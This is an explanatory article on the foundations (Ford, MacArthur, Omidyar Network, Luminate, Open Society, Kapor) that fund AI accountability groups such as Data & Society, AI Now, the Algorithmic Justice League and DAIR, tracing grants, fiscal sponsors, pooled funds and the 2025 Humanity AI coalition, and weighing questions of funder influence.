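# The foundations that fund AI ethics and accountability organizations

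## The funders and their first grants, 2013 to 2019

AI accountability organizations are nonprofits that research or contest the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They depend mostly on grants, and six funders appear repeatedly: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar Network, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. Most of the six were funding this work by 2014. The field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control, developed with a different main funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025).

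Four recipients matter most here. The scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society, a New York research institute, in 2013 to study how data-driven technology and automation affect people. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google started the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. It does policy research, and its main concerns are commercial surveillance and the consolidation of power "in very few companies". The Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded, has used art and advocacy since 2016 to make the harms of AI visible, according to Code for Science and Society, the nonprofit that now handles its grants. Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to do AI research for communities that harmful systems tend to affect first.

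### How a grant gets made

An endowed foundation funds its work with the returns from its investments, and US tax law requires it to pay out at least 5 percent of its assets each year. According to the Ford Foundation's *How we make grants*, employees called program officers look for people and organizations in their field and develop proposals with them. Each proposal then goes through a legal review and a formal approval. The officer manages the grant and keeps in touch with the grantee through visits and written reports. Ford makes about 1,400 grants a year. Anyone may apply through its website, but fewer than 1 percent of unsolicited applications receive a grant.

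MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Application Process* describes much the same sequence. A program officer invites the proposal, the applicant sends a narrative, budgets and audited accounts, and the officer writes an analysis for the foundation's leadership. Some grants also need a board vote. *Grantmaking Decisions*, an explainer from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, says that some foundations' boards keep real control, while others leave the choice to staff and treat their own sign-off as "mostly a formality".

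The young field depends heavily on a handful of foundation employees. A group that no program officer has heard of has almost no chance of getting a grant.

The terms of a grant matter about as much as its size. General operating support, also known as core support, is money the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including rent, salaries and unplanned reports. A project grant pays for specific work, usually with milestones and an end date, though it may include something toward overheads. The Ford Foundation long favored project grants. Kathy Reich, who ran its BUILD initiative, admitted in Devex's *Ford Foundation puts the grantee in the driver's seat* that the foundation's grants tended to run for one year, or two at most, and often reflected a program officer's own vision. Ford created BUILD to try to change this, committing $1 billion in more flexible funding over five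 years from 2016, and followed it with a second $1 billion in 2021.

Some groups cannot receive a foundation grant directly because they have no charitable status. They use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in the money, keeps the books and is responsible for legal compliance, sometimes for a fee. George Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* notes that newly formed nonprofits often start this way. This can make grants hard to trace. For example, a search for the Algorithmic Justice League by name among the Ford Foundation's grantees could miss three grants. In June 2019 Ford approved $212,000 of core support for the League, which its database lists under YarnLabs, Inc. Ford sent another $121,330 by the same route in April 2020. The third grant, $570,000 in May 2021 and set to run until March 2026, went through the New Venture Fund, a large fiscal sponsor in Washington.

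A university can also receive grants for an organization it houses. AI Now spent its first years inside New York University, so foundation databases list its early grants alongside the university's grants for school evaluations and photography workshops.

### Where the six funders' money came from

Ford is a typical endowed foundation and takes no donations. Edsel Ford set it up in 1936 with $25,000. He and his father, Henry, died in the 1940s and left it the equivalent of almost $4 billion, and the endowment has since grown to $16 billion. Darren Walker, president from 2013 to 2025, refocused its giving on reducing inequality, and the Technology and Society program shared that focus. Jenny Toomey, a former musician and campaigner for musicians' rights, led the program. Its program officers included Michael Brennan and Lori McGlinchey, who later became its director.

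Ford came to AI largely through civil rights. It lent its name to a standing group of advocates and technologists convened by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. In 2014 the group drew up civil rights principles for "big data". Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society*, a program summary from January 2021, credits the collaboration for Google's decision to ban targeted advertising for predatory payday loans and for city and state bans on facial recognition. This is a funder's account of its own grantee, and other campaigners worked on both issues, but it gives a fair idea of what Ford wanted its technology funding to achieve.

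MacArthur, in Chicago, is also an endowed foundation, and its money came from John D. MacArthur's insurance business. Julia Stasch was president from 2015 to 2019, when John Palfrey, a legal scholar of the internet, took over. The AI work was later part of a program called Technology in the Public Interest, where Eric Sears was the officer most closely associated with it. The foundation's *Grant Search* lists a three-year, $900,000 grant from that program to Cornell in 2017 for research on the social impacts of AI.

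Omidyar Network has a living donor, Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, who established it with his wife Pam in 2004. It combines a company that can invest for profit with a charity that makes grants. By January 2017 it had committed a total of more than $1 billion to businesses and nonprofits. Mike Kubzansky took charge in 2018, the same year it lost the team that had done most of its work on government, media and digital rights.

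That team became Luminate. It had started about ten years earlier with government transparency, on the theory that technology would let citizens hold officials to account. Stephen King, Luminate's chief executive, told the philanthropy magazine Alliance in 2019 that the Brexit vote, the election of Donald Trump and the rise of authoritarian leaders had ended that optimism. Omidyar and the board decided that groups resisting the trend needed a dedicated organization. King said the team also became a separate organization because grantees had been asking for help with management and campaigning that a standard grant did not provide, and because its staff wanted to speak up on the issues themselves.

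Luminate kept its parent's two-part structure, which King called a "dual chequebook". A charity makes the grants, and a limited liability company makes the equity investments, which were perhaps 15 percent of the portfolio. The unit had put $306 million into about 230 organizations over ten years, and King expected it to provide around $60 million in 2019. Data and digital rights was one of its four programs. King also wanted other funders to give more unrestricted money, complaining that nonprofits spend too much time writing duplicate reports for donors and arguing over whether a grant may cover salaries.

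Luminate remained part of Pierre and Pam Omidyar's philanthropy after it separated from Omidyar Network. It was the newest of seven organizations the couple managed through the Omidyar Group, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World*, a February 2019 article in Inside Philanthropy. Grants to a nonprofit from both Luminate and Omidyar Network therefore come from the same fortune.

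The Open Society Foundations, a network of foundations, also had a living donor in this period, the investor George Soros. In 2017 he disclosed that he had moved about $18 billion of his wealth into them. Their technology grants grew out of long-standing work on human rights and open government. Janet Haven, who leads Data & Society, previously worked at the foundations, as InfluenceWatch, a conservative site critical of these groups, notes.

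The Kapor Center, in Oakland, is the smallest of the six funders and was the last to begin funding any of these four organizations. Mitch Kapor made his money from Lotus, which made the 1-2-3 spreadsheet. He and his wife, Freada Kapor Klein, built the nonprofit center alongside a venture capital firm, both concerned with who gets into the technology industry and who benefits from it. The center was one of DAIR's four launch funders, along with Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, according to Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*.

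### Data & Society's funders, year by year

Data & Society has the longest record of the four. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) confirms that a "generous gift from Microsoft" launched the institute in 2013 and that Microsoft's last grant came in 2017. boyd had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009 and was still there when the statement appeared.

Data & Society also publishes its funders for every year since then. The table lists the six foundations and any technology companies among them. Each grant appears under the year the institute lists it, so a gap may just mean that an earlier grant was still running.

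| Year | From the six | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | none | Microsoft |
| 2014 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Luminate | Microsoft, Samsung Accelerator |
| 2015 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society | Bloomberg (with NY Media Lab) |
| 2016 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Luminate | Microsoft |
| 2017 | Ford, Open Society | Microsoft |
| 2018 | Ford, MacArthur | none |
| 2019 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Luminate | none |
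| 2020 | none | none |
| 2021 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society | none |
| 2022 | Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Luminate, Omidyar Network | none |
| 2023 | Ford, MacArthur | none |
| 2024 | MacArthur, Open Society, Omidyar Network | none |

The entries for Luminate in 2014 and 2016 must be Omidyar Network grants that the institute relabeled after the split, because Luminate did not exist in those years. A press report from the time also names Omidyar as a backer. Kapor never appears. Many other funders do, including the Knight, Sloan, Robert Wood Johnson and Hewlett foundations and the National Science Foundation, so the six were never the institute's only funders.

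The corporate column includes two organizations that are not companies but had company money behind them. The 2018 list has the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up in 2016, and the 2024 list has a technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame that carries IBM's name. In January 2020 the institute adopted a gift acceptance policy that rules out donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values, or whose support might look like influence over its work. The policy also rules out anonymous gifts, so the "Anonymous" on the 2022 list is presumably a donor whom the institute knows and the public does not, which the policy allows.

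Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported in January 2015 that the MacArthur Foundation had given the new institute $1.2 million in two grants. The foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* page lists them as $400,000 and $875,000, a total of $1.275 million. Both were project grants, and only the smaller one was about AI. It paid for research on "intelligent systems" that exercise judgment in place of human managers in medicine, finance, transportation and security. The larger one concerned privacy and trust in young people's online learning, an existing MacArthur interest. Inside Philanthropy said the money came from a program that made about five grants a year for emerging and unproven subjects. It also noted that an earlier MacArthur initiative had funded boyd's dissertation research.

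From 2016 MacArthur gave general support, starting with $400,000 for two years, then $600,000 for two years in 2018, $900,000 for three years in 2020 and $1.4 million for three years in 2024. Annual general support rose from $200,000 to about $467,000. MacArthur also continued to make small project grants, such as $41,000 for a study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York. The 14 grants between 2014 and 2024 total $4.76 million, about 70 percent of it unrestricted.

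MacArthur gave Data & Society a lot of money for a single foundation, but its general support averaged only about $300,000 a year in the period that includes 2020. That is roughly 5 percent of the institute's 2020 revenue, which InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society* profile puts at $6.46 million.

John Palfrey, MacArthur's current president, was a founding director of Data & Society and served from 2013 to 2017, according to the institute's page about him. The timing suggests that this tie did not lead to MacArthur's support. When the foundation made its first grants to the institute, Palfrey was head of Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Massachusetts, and he left the institute's board about two years before he joined MacArthur. The two largest general support grants, in 2020 and 2024, were made during his presidency, but they continued support that began under his predecessors, and nothing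 in the record suggests he steered them. The overlap does show how few people were involved. Palfrey also sits on the board of the Knight Foundation, another regular donor to the institute, and he once ran the Harvard center that became one of two anchors of the field's first large joint fund.

### AI Now and the 2017 fund

AI Now began as a 2016 symposium, which MacArthur supported with $25,000. MacArthur gave $10,000 for the next symposium, in July 2017, and later that year gave $1.5 million in general support over four years and three months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page. The institute launched at the university that November. The Ford Foundation approved its first grant to AI Now in October 2017, giving $250,000 to fund a single post, a "Civil Rights Program Associate" who would guide research on AI and civil rights. Its next grant, in August 2019,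 was also $250,000. Ford labels that grant core support, although it was for one part of the institute, the policy research program.

Omidyar money, through Luminate, may have matched MacArthur's. The *AI Now Institute* entry in Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, lists $1.5 million from Luminate in 2017. The entry lists the grant twice, probably in error, and dates it a year before Luminate began, so the figure is at best a lead to check. In 2019 the Sloan Foundation, which is not one of the six, paid for a three-year study of the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems.

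Technology companies also provided funding. AI Now's own list of past funders included Microsoft Research and DeepMind when InfluenceWatch copied it into its *AI Now Institute* profile in June 2024. By then, the institute had stopped accepting corporate money.

The largest sum of the period came from a pooled fund, in which one joint body gives out money from several donors. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund on January 10, 2017. Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, committed $10 million each. Knight committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. The Miami Foundation was the fiscal sponsor. Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Kapor were not among the backers. Hoffman's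 share was technology money, and GeekWire noted that Microsoft had completed its $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn the month before.

The first grants, totaling $7.6 million for nine organizations, followed on July 10, 2017, the date of Data & Society's (2017) announcement of its own award. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists $5.9 million for the two anchors and $1.7 million for the other seven, including AI Now and Data & Society. AI Now was to study bias, data collection and healthcare, and Data & Society the human labor that AI systems depend on and tend to hide.

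The later rounds kept to that pattern. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund for the consultancy Caribou Digital, counted $23.3 million in grants to 39 organizations over five years. They put the amount raised at $26 million, which leaves out Pallotta. The two anchors received $14.5 million of the grant money, or 62 percent. Academic institutions received 80 percent, a share that probably includes AI Now as part of New York University. Four advocacy groups, among them the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, shared 5 percent. Most of the grants outside the anchors went to groups that the fund's director or the anchors already knew. The fund held one open call, in 2019, and awarded $750,000 through it.

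One in four grantees linked its work to a specific change in policy or company practice. The public-sector changes were all local and in the United States, such as limits on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Seven of the 39 grantees reported nothing beyond papers or prototypes. These figures rely heavily on the grantees' own accounts. Grantees gave 25 of the evaluators' 30 interviews, and only eight of the 37 organizations that received a survey answered it. Etulain and colleagues also thought the fund should have spread its money across more countries and beyond universities. For the accountability groups, the fund was a modest source of project money, and the foundations that gave from their own budgets mattered more to whether the groups could keep staff.

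### What Ford was spending by 2021

Ford's Technology and Society program had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees, according to a January 2021 summary, an average of about $119,000 per grantee. The budget was less than 3 percent of Ford's total giving, which exceeded half a billion dollars a year. Only part of it went to AI, because the program also funded work on broadband access, net neutrality, privacy, disinformation and the upkeep of digital infrastructure.

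Two other sources of money were separate from the annual budget. A fund for "public interest technology", which trains technologists and places them in government and nonprofits, had $50 million for 2020 to 2022. BUILD had $38 million for 27 of the technology grantees, about $1.4 million each.

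## Independence from technology companies, 2020 to 2024

Timnit Gebru's job at Google ended on December 2, 2020. She co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had clashed with Google's management over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She tweeted that Google had "immediately fired" her, but Google disputes her account. In the following months, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and reorganized its AI ethics teams, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group*.

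Some of the best-known critics of AI companies were working for those companies at the time, or had been until recently. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called for strict regulation of facial recognition and asked technology companies to protect employees who refuse projects on grounds of conscience. Its title page lists Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research, as well as at AI Now. These ties did not stop them from criticizing the industry, at least for a while.

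Other critics worried about subtler influence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It argued that this funding buys companies a responsible public image, influences universities' decisions and the questions scientists ask, and helps companies find receptive academics. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the industry's dominance of AI research left critics "in a treacherous position" both inside and outside universities.

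### DAIR's founding money

Gebru launched DAIR exactly a year after she left Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) named four funders: Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said in the release that public interest research on AI should be "free from corporate constraints". Tech Brew put the total funding at $3.7 million and named the Rockefeller Foundation as a fifth funder.

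Three of the five shares are public. The Ford Foundation approved $1 million of core support in October 2021, to run until March 2024. The MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* page lists another $1 million over two years for DAIR to use "across all aspects of its operations". The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 for DAIR, along with $300,000 for Black in AI, a group Gebru co-founded to bring more Black researchers into the field. If nobody else contributed to the $3.7 million, Kapor and Open Society gave about $1.5 million between them.

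One of DAIR's first projects used aerial images to study how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. The analysis suggested that most of the vacant land in one poor, densely populated region had become housing for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017. A technology company seems unlikely to have funded this work. According to The Washington Post, Gebru wanted researchers to stay in their own communities instead of moving to Silicon Valley, and she hoped the funding would spare them academia's grueling publication schedule.

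The first grants covered roughly two years, and both of the largest known funders renewed in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million for the two years to September 2025, and MacArthur gave $450,000 for 11 months. Together, the renewals provided about $1 million a year while both were running. In 2025 MacArthur added $800,000 of general operating support for 22 months, according to the MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. This grant went directly to DAIR rather than through its fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society, as the earlier grants had.

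### How AI Now stopped taking company money

Unlike DAIR, AI Now once had corporate funders. In December 2019, The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* described it as "partially funded by Microsoft, Google, and DeepMind". The institute dates its independence to mid-2022 and says on its website that from then on it "does not accept" money from companies, and that this covers the technology firms it investigates.

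The change probably happened no later than that date. The AI Now Institute gives the same date for operating as an independent organization and for refusing corporate money, but the refusal may have come first. The Intercept may also have been describing gifts that had already run out. The policy is a little less firm than it sounds, because AI Now says in the funding section of the same page that it "does not currently take" corporate money.

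Five foundations funded AI Now in June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch: Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Luminate. MacArthur, which had given $1.5 million in 2017, was by then listed as a past funder. Omidyar Network and Luminate both drew on Pierre Omidyar's eBay fortune, so AI Now's money came from fewer than five independent sources.

The terms of AI Now's funding improved. The Ford Foundation's first grant, in 2017, paid for a single civil rights post. AI Now says its grants generally support its broad goals and are "not earmarked to specific projects". In November 2025 Ford gave $367,500 in general support for work on concentrated power in the technology industry, but only for one year. Ford paid it to AI Now Institute Inc, the institute's own legal entity. A few weeks earlier, the institute had still listed Aspiration, a technology nonprofit, as its fiscal sponsor.

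### The Algorithmic Justice League's grants

Ford made three core grants totaling about $1.98 million to the Algorithmic Justice League between August 2020 and August 2023. Two earlier grants through YarnLabs bring Ford's total since 2019 to about $2.3 million.

The MacArthur Foundation started with small grants for specific purposes. Its *YarnLabs* page lists a $45,000 grant in 2019 for a study of how to build image datasets of people, and a $25,000 grant in 2020 for the League's team to attend the Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary that features the League's work. MacArthur moved to flexible support in 2023, and the Heising-Simons Foundation also gave flexible support that year. The table lists the three foundations' grants from 2020 to 2023.

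| Approved | Funder | Amount | Length | Fiscal sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 (project) | 2 months | YarnLabs |
| April 2020 | Ford Foundation | $121,330 | 1 year | YarnLabs |
| August 2020 | Ford Foundation | $78,670 | 1 year | New Venture Fund |
| May 2021 | Ford Foundation | $570,000 | 5 years | New Venture Fund |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | $1,330,000 | 3 years | Code for Science and Society |
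| 2023 | MacArthur Foundation | $250,000 | 1 year | Code for Science and Society |
| 2023 | Heising-Simons Foundation | $400,000 | not stated | Code for Science and Society |

Ford's two grants from 2020 have the same stated purpose and add up to exactly $200,000. The League changed fiscal sponsors between them, so Ford probably split one award to send the rest of the money to the new sponsor. Anyone who measures a funder's commitment by its number of grants would count this award twice.

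The five-year grant of 2021 offered the most security but the least money per year, about $114,000. The 2023 grant was worth about $443,000 a year. The two overlapped from July 2023 to March 2026, giving the League about $557,000 a year from Ford. The first grant ended in March 2026 and the second in June, so the League had generous core support but still had to worry about losing both grants within a few months.

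Ford's database labels the $570,000 grant from 2021 "Social Bond", and DAIR's first $1 million has the same label. A social bond is debt that an institution sells to investors to pay for social programs. MacArthur sold $125 million of these bonds during the pandemic to fund what its *Equitable Recovery* page calls a "one-time set of grants". If Ford's bonds worked the same way, $1.57 million of its early support for the two groups was borrowed money that it could not simply repeat. In August 2023 Ford approved new grants for both groups, labeled "Regular".

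Those two grants totaled $2.43 million, and all of it went through Code for Science and Society. Fiscal sponsorship had let DAIR and the League start quickly, but by 2023 one sponsor was handling most of the known foundation money for both. Any serious problems at the sponsor would have affected both groups at once. The Ford Foundation seems to have recognized the sponsor's importance, since in May 2024 it gave Code for Science and Society $300,000 in general support, partly for its work as a fiscal sponsor.

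### The pledge of November 2023

In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, alongside a speech by US Vice President Kamala Harris. Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Kapor took part, but Luminate did not. The other five were the Packard, Heising-Simons and Mozilla foundations, the Wallace Global Fund and Democracy Fund, another organization that Omidyar finances.

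The members adopted five aims that Harris had set out:

- protecting democracy and people's rights and freedoms
- using AI to innovate in the public interest
- giving workers more power as AI changes their jobs
- making AI models and the companies behind them more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules

This was aligned grantmaking, in which each foundation makes grants from its own budget toward shared goals. The 2017 fund, by contrast, pooled $27 million and ended with an outside evaluation. Aligned grantmaking is easier to set up because no board has to hand over control of its money, but it is much harder to check.

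The Ford Foundation announcement does not identify any grantees, the spending period, or the amount any member is contributing. It says the philanthropies "are collectively contributing" the money, and it describes its examples as "ongoing work" that builds on years of investment. At least some of the $200 million was therefore money the members had already committed or would have spent anyway, but the announcement does not say how much.

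Divided evenly, the total comes to $20 million per member, more than the $14 million annual budget of Ford's entire technology program in 2021. That sum must therefore cover several years of grants, a broad definition of AI work, or both. The definition was broad enough to include computer science education, election disinformation and industrial policy, so the accountability organizations could expect only part of the money.

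Ford had approved its $2.43 million for DAIR and the League three months before the announcement. The pledge's wording did not prevent Ford from counting those grants toward it, or Heising-Simons from counting its $400,000 for the League. The members did promise to coordinate new actions and to meet in 2024 to review their progress. That coordination may have mattered more to grantees than the total amount pledged.

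### Can a few foundations steer their critics?

Gebru criticized DAIR's own funding model at about the time it opened. In a Guardian op-ed quoted by Tech Brew, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". She added that antagonizing a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

Her point about technology leaders fits some funders better than others. Kapor was the only one of DAIR's five funders whose money came from a technology company. Ford's fortune came from cars, MacArthur's from insurance, Rockefeller's from oil and Open Society's from investing. AI Now relied more on technology money because Omidyar was one of its funders. Four of the ten members of the 2023 pledge (Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund, Kapor and Packard) draw on technology fortunes, and a fifth, the Mozilla Foundation, owns the company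 that makes the Firefox browser.

Her second point, about antagonizing funders, applies to all of them, because a foundation whose money came from cars can decline to renew a grant as easily as one whose money came from software.

The most detailed account of how foundation money can fail to produce independence is an article in The Intercept. Its author had spent 14 months in the AI ethics group that Joichi Ito ran at the MIT Media Lab, one of the two anchors of the 2017 fund. In December 2018, the author and several colleagues urged Ito to take the lab out of the Partnership on AI, which industry had founded. They objected to a draft statement on California's bail reform, which they thought lent legitimacy to software that scores defendants before trial. The author argued that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors should allow the lab to take a bold position.

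Ito agreed with much of the criticism in private, telling one financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed in the Partnership. This is one participant's account, and Ito did not respond to requests for comment. It describes a grantee that had plenty of foundation money but whose director also wanted access to companies and investors, and he seems to have put that access ahead of his objections. Until 2019 Ito also sat on the boards of MacArthur and Knight, so funder and grantee were not clearly separate.

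The article includes evidence for the other side in a parenthesis: "Omidyar funds The Intercept." An outlet that Omidyar funded had published an attack on a fund that Omidyar Network helped create. One example proves little, but a donor who tightly controlled critics would presumably have prevented it.

In the conservative version of this objection, donors use the critics to influence the government. InfluenceWatch repeats a Daily Wire report that groups funded by Omidyar, including AI Now, used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The Federal Trade Commission did appoint three of AI Now's leaders as advisers in November 2021, but InfluenceWatch offers no evidence that Omidyar influenced the appointments. In 2023, critics of AI safety funding made a similar complaint about a different donor's influence in Washington.

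Grantees defend their independence first by pointing to their written policies. Data & Society concedes that relying on donations carries "risks to the integrity and independence of our work". Before it accepts a gift, it considers the donor's ethics, the other groups the donor supports and any conditions attached. It also publishes its tax filings and audited accounts every year, along with a list of its funders. AI Now Institute says it does not let funders or affiliated institutions "dictate our areas of research" or influence its findings.

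These policies deal well with unsuitable donors but do much less about a suitable donor that provides a third of the budget. Neither statement limits how much may come from one foundation, and a promise not to be influenced is hard for outsiders to test. Data & Society's disclosures are more useful than the promises because readers can at least compare who funded the institute with what it published.

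General operating support is a better answer, though a partial one. A funder that pays for a single post or study chooses the subject, as Ford did with AI Now in 2017, whereas general support lets the grantee start work the funder never asked for. The funder still decides whether to renew, which is what worried Gebru. Longer grants help with that, but AI Now's latest Ford grant and the League's MacArthur grant each ran for 12 months.

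Having several funders also helps, as long as they decide separately. If Ford disliked a report, DAIR could in principle turn to MacArthur, Kapor or Open Society. But all four joined the 2023 pledge and promised to coordinate. Coordination can save grantees from duplicate applications and fill gaps in the field, but it also makes a group that loses favor with one funder more likely to lose favor with the others.

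Gebru planned for DAIR to earn some of its income by advising organizations that need help with AI ethics, and Tech Brew reported that the institute would increasingly rely on this work to secure its independence. Foundations could not withhold these fees, but clients could leave, and some of the most likely clients are companies that build or use AI. Consulting had not replaced grants by 2025, when MacArthur gave DAIR its $800,000.

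Gebru's op-ed also called for dedicated government funding for independent AI research. That would add a source of funding outside industry and philanthropy, although she wrote in the same piece that technology leaders also control the government's research agenda.

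## A $500 million coalition and new leaders, 2025 to 2026

On October 14, 2025, ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year initiative that they valued at $500 million. Six had also joined the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard. The Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment were new. Open Society, Heising-Simons, the Wallace Global Fund and Democracy Fund had joined the 2023 pledge but did not join Humanity AI. Luminate joined neither.

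The newcomers widened the subject. Mellon is best known for funding the arts and humanities, and Lumina for education after high school. The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement lists five issue areas:

- democracy, including people's rights and freedoms
- education
- humanities and culture, including the protection of artists' work from theft
- labor and the economy
- security, from driverless cars to automated decisions about credit

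Each member committed to making grants in at least one of the coalition's focus areas. A foundation could therefore meet its commitment by helping artists defend their copyright, without funding any studies of facial recognition.

### A pooled fund and ten separate budgets

Humanity AI's money reaches grantees by two routes. The first is a pooled fund run by its fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors. A steering committee of funders sets the overall direction, according to Humanity AI's *Executive Director*, a job notice that offered $200,000 to $300,000 a year to run the initiative.

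The second route is aligned grantmaking, in which each foundation's own grants count toward the shared total, as in the 2023 pledge. The alignment can be loose. Humanity AI describes itself as supporting work based in the United States, but MacArthur granted $2 million to the London School of Economics in February 2026.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $500 million is new. The MacArthur Foundation has written of "more than $500 million in new investments over the next five years", a firmer claim than the 2023 coalition made, since its announcement described "ongoing work". But neither of MacArthur's announcements gives each member's share or its spending on AI before October 2025, which outsiders would need to distinguish additional grants from renewals. For example, Ford's $367,500 for AI Now came a month after the launch and fits the coalition's aims, but it also continues a relationship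 that began in 2017.

$500 million over ten foundations and five years averages $10 million per foundation per year, but the actual shares are probably very uneven. Ford could probably reach that average without a larger budget, because its Technology and Society program was already spending $14 million a year in 2021, though only partly on AI. For Kapor, the smallest of the six funders, $10 million a year would be a lot.

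Spread evenly, the $500 million would come to $100 million a year. By September 2026, MacArthur had announced $10 million in aligned grants and the pooled fund had awarded or set aside about $18 million, a total of less than 6 percent of the $500 million. Aligned grants from the other nine foundations presumably make up some of the difference, but an outsider would have to search nine sets of records and guess which grants count.

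### The first grants

MacArthur announced eight aligned grants in February 2026. It calls them "representative", but they seem to be the whole batch because they add up to exactly $10 million. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million. Data & Society received $500,000 for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI.

MacArthur's new grant to AI Now was larger than its $1.5 million grant of 2017. The foundation had stopped funding the institute by 2024. The new money is for expanding AI Now's existing work on national security, so MacArthur chose which part of the institute would grow.

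The pooled fund made its first awards on May 12, 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the fullest breakdown. Ten organizations, including AI Now and DAIR, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. In its first phase, the project will hold meetings in libraries with the Digital Public Library of America. The remaining $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

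Other versions of the same announcement have shorter lists. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names nine of the ten $500,000 recipients, and Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names seven, leaving out DAIR. Both present their lists as partial, but the grants on Omidyar Network's list add up to $6.5 million instead of $8 million.

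The table shows what the four accountability organizations received from these two rounds.

| Organization | MacArthur, February 2026 | Pooled fund, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | $3 million (AI Civics) |
| DAIR | none | $500,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | none | none |

Three of the four therefore shared $6.5 million of the $18 million awarded, more than a third, although some of the AI Civics money may go to the library partner. The project is worth well over half of everything MacArthur gave Data & Society between 2014 and 2024. Because it is a project grant, it commits the institute to a large piece of public engagement without doing much for its other research.

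The League's absence came at a bad time, because its core grants from Ford were running out.

The other grantees vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations and the industry-founded Partnership on AI each received as much from the pool as AI Now did. The funders evidently wanted to support groups that work with AI companies as well as groups that confront them.

### An open call without democracy or security

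Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for applications on September 10 and closed it on October 21. It was much larger than the 2017 fund's only call, and it sought applicants who had never thought of themselves as having a role in AI.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The fund could make ten grants of $1 million or 133 of $75,000, and it has not set aside separate amounts for large and small awards. Communities must set a project's goals, not just advise on them. Projects that build on AI models get priority if they use open-weight or open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

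These rules exclude work that is only research, including much of what AI Now and Data & Society publish. A coalition of workers fighting AI surveillance in their workplace could apply. So could artists who use their work to challenge AI systems, which is close to what the Algorithmic Justice League does.

The call covers education, labor and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and security, the two areas that include civil rights and automated decisions about credit. Humanity AI gives no reason. Several of the May grants went to policy and civil liberties groups, so it may be balancing its portfolio. There is no evidence that the funders wanted to avoid a fight with Washington, though that could also explain the choice.

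### Who is in charge

The table covers the three of the six funders that have been most prominent in Humanity AI, along with the coalition itself.

| Organization | Leader | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Heather Gerken, president since November 2025 | Lori McGlinchey, director of Technology and Society as of May 2026 |
| MacArthur | John Palfrey, president since 2019 | A director of "AI Opportunity", a post advertised in October 2025 |
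| Omidyar Network | Michele Jawando, chief executive | Jawando speaks for it on Humanity AI |
| Humanity AI | Beth Goldberg, executive director since July 2026 | A steering committee of funders sets the direction |

MacArthur's new post is in a program on AI, the economy and the workforce that aims to widen the range of people who create the technology and benefit from it. This is a more hopeful subject than those most accountability organizations work on.

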